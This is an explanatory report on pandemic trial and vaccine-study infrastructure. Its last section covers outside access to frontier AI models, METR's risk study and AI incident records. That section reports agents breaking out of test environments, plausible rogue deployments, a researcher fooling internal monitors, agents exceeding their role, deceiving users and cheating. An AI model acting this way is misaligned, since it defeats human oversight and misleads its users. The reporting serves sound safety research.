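The design removes the bias from frailty only under a stricter condition. The table below uses the same invented population, with patients who have other chest infections as the controls.

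| Hospital admissions | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Estimated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 58 | 235 | – |
| Other chest infections, if frailty raises their risk tenfold | 290 | 470 | 60% |
| Other chest infections, if frailty raises their risk threefold | 220 | 260 | 71% |

If frailty raises the risk of both COVID-19 and other infections tenfold, the bias cancels out and the estimate is correct, but if it raises the risk of other infections by less, the vaccine looks more effective than it is.

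European teams, including Danish and Scottish researchers, had used this design for influenza in the winter before the pandemic, so they already had experience with it when COVID-19 vaccines arrived (Rose, Kissling and colleagues, 2020, *Interim 2019/20 influenza vaccine effectiveness*).

### EAVE II in Scotland

EAVE II revived EAVE, one of the hibernating British influenza studies. Several of its researchers had used Scottish records in a separate study to estimate the effectiveness of the 2009 H1N1 vaccine. *Early Pandemic Evaluation and Enhanced Surveillance of COVID-19 (EAVE II)* (Simpson, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) set out the plan in June 2020, six months before vaccination began. It specified the records, the main statistical models and the formula for effectiveness, but did not name a vaccine because none yet existed. The study's ethics reference number, 12/SS/0201, suggests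 that the original approval dated from 2012.

The database linked records for 5.4 million people, about 99% of Scotland's population. Scotland began vaccinating on 8 December 2020. Vasileiou, Simpson and colleagues posted the first estimate 73 days later, on 19 February 2021, in *Effectiveness of First Dose of COVID-19 Vaccines Against Hospital Admissions in Scotland*. Four weeks after a first dose, the Pfizer vaccine appeared to reduce hospital admissions by 85% (95% confidence interval 76% to 91%) and the AstraZeneca vaccine by 94% (73% to 99%).

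Little of that delay was set-up time. Scotland started using the AstraZeneca vaccine on 4 January, so its first recipients reached day 28 on 1 February, and the team published 18 days later. It is less clear how much the dormant protocol contributed. The team had nine months between the declaration of a pandemic and the first vaccination, which might have been enough to get a new study approved, but creating the linked records in that time would have been much harder.

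The result was useful to British officials, who had delayed second doses, because the study measured the effect of one dose. But the apparent protection began too soon after vaccination. Evans noted that the first version found a 47% benefit in the second week, which he attributed mostly to bias. In the revised analysis, which covered vaccinations up to 22 February, admissions were 75% lower even in the first week. Dean (2021), in *Hospital admissions due to COVID-19 in Scotland after one dose of vaccine*, called such a rapid benefit implausible.

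The Scottish team had a reasonable explanation. The health service asked people to postpone their appointment if they had symptoms, had recently tested positive or were isolating, so people vaccinated on a given day were unlikely to be about to go into hospital. This bias should fade within a couple of weeks. Dean warned that some of the difference might last longer, for example if the vaccinated group was generally healthier.

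For the two vaccines together, the revised analysis estimated 89% effectiveness four weeks after the first dose, or a relative risk of 0.11. If the first week's apparent benefit of 75% was entirely bias and that bias persisted unchanged, a rough correction gives a relative risk of 0.11 / 0.25 = 0.44, or only 56% effectiveness. The same correction using the second week's smaller apparent benefit of 54% gives 76%. The vaccines still prevented many admissions on either assumption, but the published interval of 83% to 92% greatly understated the uncertainty.

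The team also ran a check that treated everyone as if they had been vaccinated two months earlier than they were. It found no difference between the groups, which is evidence against a large, lasting difference in health. Dean recommended more checks of this kind, including estimates of the vaccine's apparent effect on an unrelated disease.

The revised figures were 91% for Pfizer and 88% for AstraZeneca, which reversed the order of the two vaccines. The first version's confidence intervals had overlapped widely, and the researchers had cautioned against comparing the vaccines, which had gone to different groups of people. Even the revised AstraZeneca estimate was based on only 11 admissions among vaccinated people in the fifth week, although the database covered 5.4 million people.

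The team could later use the same records for other questions and study designs. *COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against symptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infection and severe COVID-19 outcomes* describes a cohort study and a test-negative study of a form of the Delta variant, both using EAVE II data from June to October 2021.

### The Clalit study in Israel

Dagan and colleagues used the records of one insurer, Clalit, rather than a state register, although their study is often described as national. Clalit is Israel's largest health insurer and covers 4.7 million people, or 53% of the population. It had kept clinic, hospital and laboratory data together for more than two decades and updated them daily. The study appeared on 24 February 2021, 66 days after its first participants received the vaccine and 23 days after enrolment closed.

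*Designs for Vaccine Studies* uses the study by Dagan and colleagues as an example of one that imitates a trial. The researchers matched people by age, sex, neighbourhood, population group, pregnancy, number of risk conditions and number of past influenza vaccinations. The last was a rough guide to their attitude to vaccination and health care. The researchers left out health workers, nursing home residents and people confined to their homes, whose risks varied too much to match well. Each group had 596,618 people.

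| Outcome | Effectiveness 14–20 days after first dose (95% confidence interval) | Effectiveness from 7 days after second dose (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded infection | 46% (40–51) | 92% (88–95) |
| Illness with symptoms | 57% (50–63) | 94% (87–98) |
| Hospital admission | 74% (56–86) | 87% (55–100) |
| Severe illness | 62% (39–80) | 92% (75–100) |
| Death | 72% (19–100) | Too few deaths |

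The study recorded 229 severe cases, compared with 10 in the trial, and its data allowed a separate analysis of people aged 70 or over. After two doses, this group had about the same protection against illness as younger adults. Protection seemed slightly lower in people with several chronic conditions.

The check on the first days after vaccination worked better than in Scotland. Unvaccinated people had somewhat more infections at the start, probably because people who feel ill put off vaccination. The two groups then had similar infection rates until about day 12, when the rates began to diverge, as they had in the trial. With matching only by age and sex, the gap opened earlier and was wider, which is good evidence that using the detailed records removed bias left by the simpler comparison. The close agreement with the trial, which found 95% protection against symptomatic illness after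 two doses, is also reassuring.

Some differences remained between the groups. About 20% of the unvaccinated group smoked, compared with 16% of the vaccinated group. Strict matching also made the sample less typical. So many older people had received the vaccine that few unvaccinated ones were left to match them with, and only 3.7% of participants were 80 or over. Privacy rules prevented Clalit from sharing the data, so outsiders could read the protocol but not repeat the analysis on the same records.

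The more important limit was that participants spent an average of only 15 days in the study, so it could not show whether protection would last. Israel had a new wave of infections in June 2021. In *Effectiveness of mRNA BNT162b2 Vaccine 6 Months after Vaccination among Patients*, Kertes, Baruch Gez and colleagues (2022) found from Maccabi's records that antibody levels had fallen steadily over six months, and that people vaccinated early in the campaign were more likely to become infected. The February estimate of 92% protection against infection was probably accurate for early 2021, but a government that treated it as permanent would have been wrong by the summer.

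### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

National registers also helped measure rare harms, although doctors noticed them first. In March 2021, several countries reported unusual blood clots in people who had recently received the AstraZeneca vaccine, and one person died in Denmark. Norway paused use of the vaccine on 11 March. Norwegian and Danish researchers then quickly began a joint study, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Norwegian-Danish study of rare side effects in connection with AstraZeneca vaccination published*.

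In *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S*, Pottegård and colleagues (2021) examined the hospital records of 281,264 people aged 18 to 65 for 28 days after a first dose. They used pre-pandemic rates from the registers to calculate how many clots would normally occur among people of the same age and sex, rather than matching each vaccinated person with an unvaccinated one.

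| Outcome | Observed divided by expected (95% confidence interval) | Extra cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clots in veins | 1.97 (1.50–2.54) | 11 |
| Clots in the veins of the brain | 20.25 (8.14–41.73) | 2.5 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and other arterial events | 0.97 (0.77–1.20) | None found |

The first row compares 59 cases with an expected 30. The second implies about seven cases, when fewer than one would normally have occurred in a group of that size. Without a general database of past illness, nobody could have said how unusual seven cases were.

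The vaccinated group was healthier than the comparison population, with 15 deaths against 44 expected. The expected number of clots may therefore have been too high as well, in which case the study understated the harm. But publicity about clots may have led doctors to look for them more carefully in vaccinated people. Neither effect could plausibly explain a twentyfold increase in brain clots, but both make the smaller increases harder to interpret.

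The Scottish study *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* illustrates that difficulty. It used EAVE II data to compare people who had these conditions with similar people who did not. After an AstraZeneca dose, bleeding appeared to be 1.48 times as common and arterial clots 1.22 times. The researchers then compared each patient's risk in the weeks after vaccination with their risk at other times, as OHDSI had done for hydroxychloroquine. The ratios fell to 0.95 and 0.97, showing no sign of harm. For a disorder that lowers platelet counts, the ratio fell from 5.77 to 1.98 but remained statistically significant.

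The Danish–Norwegian paper came out on 5 May, 55 days after Norway's pause, but the Norwegian Institute of Public Health had shared results with Norwegian, Danish and international authorities throughout that period. The institute advised Norway to stop using the vaccine, while the European Medicines Agency concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks. The institute saw no contradiction between the two positions, because a country with few infections and other vaccines available gains less from using a vaccine that carries a rare risk.

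### Japan, the Philippines and the United States

Japan and the Philippines had no readily available national vaccination database, and neither could quickly adapt its disease surveillance to measure vaccine effectiveness. Arashiro, Berba and colleagues recruited clinics and hospitals instead, as they describe in *Experience conducting COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). Already overworked staff had to establish each patient's vaccination history from a card, a medical chart or the patient's memory.

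In Japan, 16 clinics and hospitals joined a study of symptomatic infection and 29 hospitals joined one of severe illness. The team delivered several reports to the government's advisory board, but could not always keep up with officials' questions, especially about severe disease. In the Philippines, the researchers had to agree on the plan with several organisations and obtain ethics approval. They then needed the hospital's lawyers to validate a memorandum of agreement and a confidentiality agreement. Vaccination began in the country in March 2021, but the report on outpatients appeared only in November 2023 and the one on hospital patients in March 2024.

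Filipino officials could not rely on Israeli results alone. Among vaccinated participants in the outpatient study, 39% had received AstraZeneca for their first course and 37% Sinovac, a Chinese vaccine, while only 18% had received Pfizer or Moderna. An earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had also reduced public confidence in vaccines, which made local evidence more valuable.

The delay made the Philippine results less reliable as well as less timely. Recruitment started just after the first Omicron wave, when many unvaccinated people had probably already been infected and gained some immunity. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of illness by 60% and a past infection cuts it by 80%. If half of the unvaccinated people but none of the vaccinated have been infected, the vaccine will appear only 33% effective. Arashiro and colleagues think the risk of remaining bias in the Philippine results is high.

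Their approach had one advantage over national records, which was that they could collect details registers rarely contain. They could ask patients whether they had been going to bars and social gatherings, and could record whether a patient needed oxygen because of COVID-19 or for another reason. For the next epidemic, the team recommends linked databases or lasting research networks, together with general study plans that ethics boards have approved in advance.

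The United States had far more medical data than either country, but the data were scattered. The US has no national patient number. States run their own vaccination registries, while hospitals and insurers hold separate medical records. A large organisation such as the Department of Veterans Affairs can link its own patients' records, much as Clalit did, but its patients are not typical of the country.

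Scattered records can also make a vaccine look less effective than it is. If someone gets a dose at a pharmacy and the hospital's database never receives the record, a researcher may count that person as unvaccinated. Suppose a vaccine is 90% effective and the database misses one vaccinated person in five. When half the population has been vaccinated, the estimated effectiveness is 88%. When nine-tenths have been, the estimate drops to 76%, because most of the people recorded as unvaccinated have actually had the vaccine. A researcher who saw the estimate fall as more people were vaccinated could easily conclude that the vaccine was wearing off.

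## Keeping research infrastructure alive after the emergency, 2021–2026

The linked records and hospital networks that researchers used in 2021 cost money every year, even without an epidemic, and they deteriorate without upkeep. Research nurses return to ordinary wards, and their replacements need training. Approvals and contracts expire, as England's emergency data notices did. Software breaks when there are changes to the record systems it reads. Hospitals favour studies with nearer deadlines, and funders turn to other priorities.

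Organisers can slow this decay by keeping a study idle but maintained, as the ASAP team did with its annual checks, or by keeping a network busy with ordinary diseases and redirecting it to a new one when needed. An idle study costs less, but its staff get little practice and its funder gets no results. Arashiro and colleagues, who had to recruit hospitals from scratch in Japan and the Philippines, recommend studying seasonal influenza and other winter infections between emergencies. In Japan, they found that regularly publishing results helped keep hospitals motivated and brought in further funding.

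### RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP turn to influenza

RECOVERY needed other diseases to study because severe COVID-19 became less common. Its comparison of aspirin with usual care enrolled 14,892 patients in under five months, ending in March 2021. Its comparison of nirmatrelvir-ritonavir, the antiviral sold as Paxlovid, enrolled 137 in the 14 months to May 2023, far too few to show whether the drug saved lives. The trial's *Development Safety Update Report* (2026) gives these figures and records the trial's move to influenza in 2023 and to other pneumonia in January 2024. The trial now has hospitals in Britain and 14 other countries.

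Recruitment has been much slower than in 2020, when RECOVERY enrolled 6,425 patients in its dexamethasone comparison in 81 days, or about 79 a day. Its comparison of the same drug in ordinary pneumonia had enrolled 1,812 by the end of March 2026, or about two a day. About 5% of these patients had died. If 5% die with usual care, the trial needs about 6,700 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. Reaching that number would take more than eight more years, even if recruitment continued all year at last winter's pace. The trial may show sooner whether the drug shortens hospital stays.

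A busy network can therefore be well practised and still take years to answer an ordinary question. For example, RECOVERY is still testing whether steroids help patients with influenza, a question the French investigators tried to answer in 2009. By March, the trial had enrolled 569 patients for this comparison.

Seasonal influenza gives the RECOVERY trial regular practice at enrolling patients. By 13 October 2025, after two and a half years of enrolment, the trial had 768 patients in its comparison of baloxavir, an influenza antiviral, according to Sandercock (2025), the chair of its independent monitoring committee, in *RECOVERY trial DMC report*. One winter added almost 600 more, bringing the total to 1,361 by 11 May 2026, according to Sandercock (2026), in *RECOVERY trial DMC report*.

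The RECOVERY trial's *Information for site staff in the UK* shows some of the upkeep involved. In November 2025, with influenza spreading unusually early, the organisers asked hospitals to check that they could recruit several patients a day, to seek extra staff if they could not, and to stock 30 boxes of baloxavir. A year earlier, the trial had run short of the drug and needed approval for a new supply arrangement. An idle trial might not have found such a problem until it was activated.

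RECOVERY also had to find new funders. The British government paid for the trial at first, but RECOVERY now lists Flu Lab, an American charity, as the funder of its influenza work. That work keeps British hospitals practised at running trials, but it depends on the charity's continued interest in one disease.

Since the pandemic, REMAP-CAP has tested the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in intensive care, where doctors had used it for years without evidence from a randomised trial. Burrell, Webb and Cheng report in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* that about 20% of patients given the drug died within 90 days, compared with about 14% of those given no antiviral. The investigators saw the results in March 2026 and alerted health authorities before the southern winter. Australian intensive care units received advice to pause the drug in critically ill patients, and the team presented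 the findings publicly in June.

According to REMAP-CAP, the result met the trial's preset threshold for inferiority, but the analysis included only 442 patients (UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*). If half had received oseltamivir, the simple formula used earlier for an invented trial would give a probability of about 95% that the drug increased deaths. RECOVERY's monitoring committee reviewed the finding and kept critically ill patients in RECOVERY's oseltamivir comparison. The trial's organisers wrote that a major harm was possible but would be very surprising. RECOVERY is unlikely to show soon whether the drug harms critically ill patients, because only 57 of the 456 patients in its comparison were on any form of ventilation when they joined.

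Even so, a trial that began before COVID-19 has given doctors reason to reconsider a standard treatment for a common disease. Such findings, which an idle protocol cannot produce, help justify the expense of staying ready.

### From ACTIV to STRIVE

In 2022, the organisers of the American ACTIV programme merged its hospital networks into a successor, STRIVE (Strategies and Treatments for Respiratory Infections and Viral Emergencies). Most of ACTIV's trials had closed by May 2023. *Preparing better*, a review of the lessons from ACTIV, reports that STRIVE has more than 300 sites on six continents, 61% of them in low- and middle-income countries. It recommends keeping such networks "warm" by having them study COVID-19 or related infections. Draghia-Akli and colleagues add that contract templates written in advance could help activate sites much faster.

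STRIVE combines the busy and idle strategies. One master protocol sets out the procedures for its observational studies, and each study has its own appendix. CHIP's *IC-SARI*, a page from a Danish research centre in the network, lists seven of these appendices. One is for a study that is recruiting people with weakened immune systems who have severe respiratory infections. Two others are for "Pathogen X", so researchers could use them to study a new disease with staff who already know the shared procedures.

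Funding is the weaker part of STRIVE's design. Its first two trials, both of COVID-19 treatments, used money left over from Operation Warp Speed, the American emergency programme for vaccines and drugs. CHIP's *STRIVE Trial 1 and 2* lists both as completed. A third trial is to test steroids in 3,000 patients with severe respiratory infections of any cause. In May 2026, the registry record for the *Steroid Treatment for Severe Acute Respiratory Infection (STAR) Trial* still listed it as not yet recruiting, though its given start date was 28 February. CHIP's *STAR* also describes it as in its start-up phase. An existing network does not guarantee a quick start when no emergency gives a trial priority.

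In February 2026, Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which sponsors STRIVE, had told staff to remove that phrase from its web pages. Four employees expected the institute to give pandemic preparedness less priority in its research funding. This does not mean NIAID has cut STRIVE, and the steroid trial would suit its new emphasis on current diseases. After such a change, a network that is useful every winter is easier to defend than one reserved for a pandemic.

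Wider American cuts also fell heavily on infectious disease research. AJMC (2025) describes an analysis of 11,008 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, of which 383 (3.5%) lost grants between February and August 2025. The share was 14.4% among infectious disease trials, according to MedPath's *NIH grant terminations disrupt 383 clinical trials affecting over 74000 participants* (2025). More than a third of the affected trials had already finished, so these percentages overstate the share of trials interrupted. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Ginexi (2026) counts at least 5,468 grants of all kinds terminated or suspended by April 2026, although courts had ordered some restored.

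ISARIC has less to maintain than a trial network does, because its main assets are a protocol and a database. It still offers the CCP for any severe acute infection of public health interest, and researchers continue to use its COVID-19 records. Its COVID-19 page has placeholder Latin text where a description of a treatment trial should be, a harmless lapse that is typical of projects whose staff have moved on. The protocol also depends on hospital staff to fill in its forms, and keeping it available does not ensure that those staff will be there.

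### Outbreaks since 2022

Later epidemics have tested some of this preparation. The table shows the time from the official declaration of an outbreak or international emergency to a trial's first participant.

| Outbreak | Trial | Time to first participant | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mpox, 2022 | Tecovirimat, United States | About 7 weeks | A network for HIV trials |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Vaccine | 4 days | Protocol, doses and trained teams |
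| Bundibugyo virus, Congo, 2026 | Antibodies and remdesivir | About 7 weeks | Protocol and research partnership |

The WHO declared mpox an international emergency on 23 July 2022. In early September, American researchers opened a trial of tecovirimat, a smallpox antiviral, through a network built for HIV research. A second trial opened in Congo that October, run by the partnership behind the PALM Ebola trial. Neither trial found that the drug made patients' sores heal faster. Existing networks allowed researchers to test a drug that many doctors were already prescribing, but the American trial again missed the peak in new cases, which had come a month before it opened.

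Uganda's vaccine trial drew on work from the previous outbreak, in 2022, when researchers wrote a randomised protocol, named principal investigators and trained teams, according to NE Herald's *Uganda*. It is the best recent case for preparing a study and leaving it idle until an outbreak, because the disease is too rare for the organisers to have kept the trial running on ordinary cases.

The largest test of this infrastructure is still under way. In May 2026 an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus, began in eastern Congo. No vaccine or treatment existed for it. A platform trial called PARTNERS enrolled its first patient on 2 July. The University of Oxford's *Patient enrolment begins in PARTNERS trial to identify the first effective treatments* (2026) attributes the fast launch to a design and partnership established before the outbreak, with long-term funding from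 Wellcome and two British public funders. KNUST, a Ghanaian university, says nobody had to assemble the protocols, partnerships and ethics approvals in a hurry.

Each patient receives supportive care and is randomly assigned to remdesivir, MBP134 (an antibody treatment), both or neither. If 40% of patients die without a drug, detecting a fall to 30% takes about 350 patients with it and 350 without. The same 700 patients can be used to test both drugs, provided that neither drug changes the other's effect. ABC News' *Researchers launch study on Ebola treatments as Congo outbreak worsens* (2026) quotes a WHO adviser who thought the trial might need as many as 1,000 patients.

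Oxford's Pandemic Sciences Institute, which coordinates PARTNERS, calls it the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments. It took seven weeks to enrol its first patient and five more to reach 100, whereas PALM took almost 16 weeks to enrol its first. But measured by cases, PARTNERS was slower to start. Doctors had already diagnosed more than 1,400, whereas PALM started when its outbreak had fewer than 500. PARTNERS also began with only one treatment centre, in a province where violence threatened health workers. Having a protocol ready probably saved weeks, but it could not make other centres safe or slow the epidemic.

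Researchers also started a trial of a drug to prevent infection, which had more than 250 participants by early October, according to ABC News' *Inside the study for a remedy to fight Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak* (2026). Vaccines took longer. Two weeks after the declaration, CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, joined a US$8.6 million effort to develop one. On 27 October, more than five months after the outbreak began, ABC News' *1st person inoculated in trial for Ebola vaccine to protect against strain* (2026) reported the first inoculation in a vaccine trial. As in 2014, it was easier to prepare a trial than a product to test in it.

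Avian influenza was a much smaller test in 2024 and 2025. The United States recorded about 70 human infections with H5N1, most of them mild, which is too few for a trial of treatments. If hospital cases became common, RECOVERY could enrol H5N1 patients without a new protocol, because it already accepts anyone in hospital with influenza A or B, and H5N1 is an influenza A virus.

### When upkeep is worth its cost

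Paying to maintain a network is justified, on average, if the yearly cost is below the yearly chance of a crisis times the value of the weeks the network would save. For a network that tests treatments, this can be written as

*C* < *p* × *q* × *w* × *d* × *v*,

where *C* is the yearly cost, *p* the yearly chance of a crisis, *q* the chance that the network finds an effective treatment, *w* the number of weeks by which it brings the answer forward, *d* the deaths that the treatment prevents each week and *v* the value of preventing one death.

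Published costs are scarce. Scoop's *Health Research Council Grant Fuels Landmark Study To Transform Treatment Of Pneumonia* reports a grant of NZ$5 million over five years for New Zealand's part in REMAP-CAP. At the same cost per resident, Britain would spend roughly £6 million a year.

For the other side, suppose that a country of Britain's size has a 3% chance each year of a severe respiratory pandemic. Such pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, or nearly one every 20 years, but the one in 2009 was mild. Suppose also that the network has an even chance of finding a treatment as good as dexamethasone, which prevented about 2.8 deaths per 100 hospital patients in RECOVERY. With 5,000 new patients a week, that is 140 deaths a week. If the network brings the answer forward by six weeks and each death prevented is worth £300,000 (ten healthy years at £30,000 each), the yearly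 benefit is

0.03 × 0.5 × 6 × 140 × £300,000 ≈ £3.8 million.

On these figures, pandemic readiness alone does not justify £6 million a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption | Justified yearly cost |
|---|---|
| As above | £3.8 million |
| 1% yearly chance of a pandemic | £1.3 million |
| Answer comes 1.4 weeks sooner | £0.9 million |
| Answer comes 20 weeks sooner | £12.6 million |
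| 15,000 new patients a week | £11.3 million |
| Each death prevented worth £2 million | £25.2 million |

The number of weeks saved is especially easy to overstate. In the invented epidemic described near the beginning, a trial that started four weeks earlier enrolled the last patient it needed only 1.4 weeks sooner. The 20-week case is more realistic when the alternative is a trial that misses the wave, or dozens of trials too small to give an answer. A network is therefore most useful where hospitals would otherwise have no way to run a large trial, and less useful where staffed research hospitals could start a new one within days, as in Britain in 2020.

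A network's ordinary research also helps justify its cost. If its findings on influenza and pneumonia are worth £4 million a year, pandemic readiness has to justify only the remaining £2 million, and the first row of the table is enough for that. An idle study produces no such findings, so it has to be cheap. The inequality also leaves out the benefit to other countries, which can use a result without paying for it. Doctors around the world adopted dexamethasone after a mainly British-funded trial, for example. This shared benefit is a good reason for governments to share the cost.

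### Would the money do more elsewhere?

A health minister could object that patients need the money now, while the pandemic may not come for decades. At £30,000 per healthy year of life, £6 million a year spent on ordinary care would buy about 200 healthy years annually. The inequality already includes this alternative, because it uses the same price to value deaths prevented in a pandemic. Under the first set of assumptions, the minister would be right to refuse to pay for readiness alone.

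NIAID's leaders make a related argument in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya, 2026). They want the institute to concentrate on diseases that affect Americans today, and expect this research to also prepare the country for the future. Nahid Bhadelia, an infectious disease specialist quoted in CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, replies that no longer caring about biological threats will not remove them and will leave the country less prepared.

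RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP partly support the argument of NIAID's leaders, since both trials stay ready by studying common diseases. But this approach works only if the institute funds trials in hospitals that could quickly enrol patients with a new infection. Laboratory research on immunity may be valuable in a pandemic, but it does not keep hospitals under contract or their night staff trained. The leaders' argument is weaker still for Ebola and related viruses, because there are too few cases between outbreaks to sustain a treatment trial.

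Others would rather spend the money on surveillance, which can detect an outbreak earlier and so help every part of the response, but research and surveillance can share much of the cost. Arashiro and colleagues recommend adding vaccine effectiveness studies to the systems that already monitor influenza-like illness and severe respiratory infections. In ordinary winters, staff would then collect the details researchers need about each patient, and researchers would not have to recruit hospitals during an epidemic.

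## Outside access to AI models and incident records before July 2026

In 2020 the English government could order hospitals to share patient records they already kept, but no comparable order existed for AI. A frontier model's developer holds most of the evidence about it, including the model itself, its training data and the transcripts of its runs. Until the summer of 2026, outside researchers mostly saw what the developer chose to show them.

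### Levels of access

Structured access gives outsiders defined rights to query or study a model and its records without receiving the model itself. By June 2026 it came in several forms, and some developers also published whole models for anyone to download.

| Type of access | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Setting tasks for a released model and recording what it does | Internal models, other users' transcripts, usually the full written reasoning |
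| Research account | The same tests on a larger scale, with free or cheaper use | Mostly the same |
| Testing before release | Studying a nearly finished model, sometimes with its reasoning | Training data, records of later use |
| Government institute's agreement | Similar tests by officials, who may have secret information about threats | Access for other researchers |
| Downloadable model | Keeping, retraining and looking inside the model | The developer's own records, and any model it has not published |

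A public interface is enough for studying common behaviour, but rare behaviour is expensive to find. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment once in 10,000 runs. For a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, a researcher needs

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000 runs.

At $5 each, 30,000 runs cost $150,000, or less with a research account. But if the developer's staff had already started a million such runs, its logs would contain about 100 examples.

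Testing before release has a longer history. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, let a nonprofit test early versions of GPT-4 before launching it in 2023, but did not let it retrain them. The team that ran those tests later became METR, an independent nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes an evaluation, published on 26 June 2026, of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that thirteen days later, that model was among those that began breaking out of an OpenAI test environment. An evaluator who has tested a model already knows something about it when an incident occurs, but still needs the incident records.

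Government institutes relied on voluntary agreements too. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and Britain's institute has also tested models before release. At a summit in Seoul that year, companies committed to considering the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". A commenter on the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* called this wording "quite soft".

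Downloadable models allow the most thorough experiments, because a researcher can run the same model years later and examine its internal workings. They are good for developing investigative methods, but researchers cannot use them to explain an incident involving a different model that only its developer can run.

### METR's study of four companies

The broadest outside study before July was METR's first Frontier Risk Report. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used agents and how the companies monitored those agents. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

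METR used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own systems. In May, it concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

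*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's posts about the project, describes the publication terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but they could make them harder for readers to check by withholding that evidence.

METR describes a project that went beyond testing models, in which one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. The researcher worked inside the company, played the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Current models would find this much harder, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately. The arrangement was temporary, and Anthropic did not announce employee-like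 access for a METR team until October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

METR says it is funded by donations but relies on AI companies for model access and free usage. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. Its willingness to publish unwelcome findings is somewhat reassuring, but readers cannot judge what it left out.

### Where the 44 incidents came from

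METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for the same project, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on three models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies, privately and anonymously | 2 |

The four companies thus supplied only two incidents that METR could not have found in its own tests or in public documents. Anthropic's large share of the public cases probably reflects how much it publishes more than how often its agents misbehave. The list also doesn't show how common misbehaviour is, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs the incidents came from. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those it thought most interesting.

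In 25 of the incidents, the agent both exceeded its permitted role and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase its traces would be less likely to get onto the list, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

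METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, recruited mainly through the software site GitHub, universities, social media and its own contacts. This was not a survey of the four companies' staff, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents thought AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points, so even the lower figures may be too high. The questionnaire also asked about cases in which an AI took a harmful action and tried to hide it, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse those answers. It recommended repeating the survey inside major AI companies.

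### Public incident databases

Several public databases record AI incidents, but they define an incident differently (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD calls an event an incident only if harm has occurred, although its monitor also records hazards. An agent that escapes from a test but damages nothing might therefore count as an incident in the AI Incident Database and only as a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

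The databases rely mainly on news reports, public disclosures and submissions from the public. A typical entry in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* concerns a group, reportedly linked to the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage. It summarises what Anthropic disclosed and links to coverage. Researchers can use such an entry to find cases and compare types of harm, but not to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

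AI also lacked a widely used system for reporting near misses. Such a system would matter for agents, since a failed attempt to get around a safeguard can reveal as much as a successful one. Automated monitoring inside companies does not fully replace human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

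### Reporting laws

Legislators had begun to require reports to governments, but not all the duties applied by June 2026.

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Not yet applicable |
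| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers AI systems used in ways the EU classes as high-risk, such as in medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents under a separate rule since August 2025.

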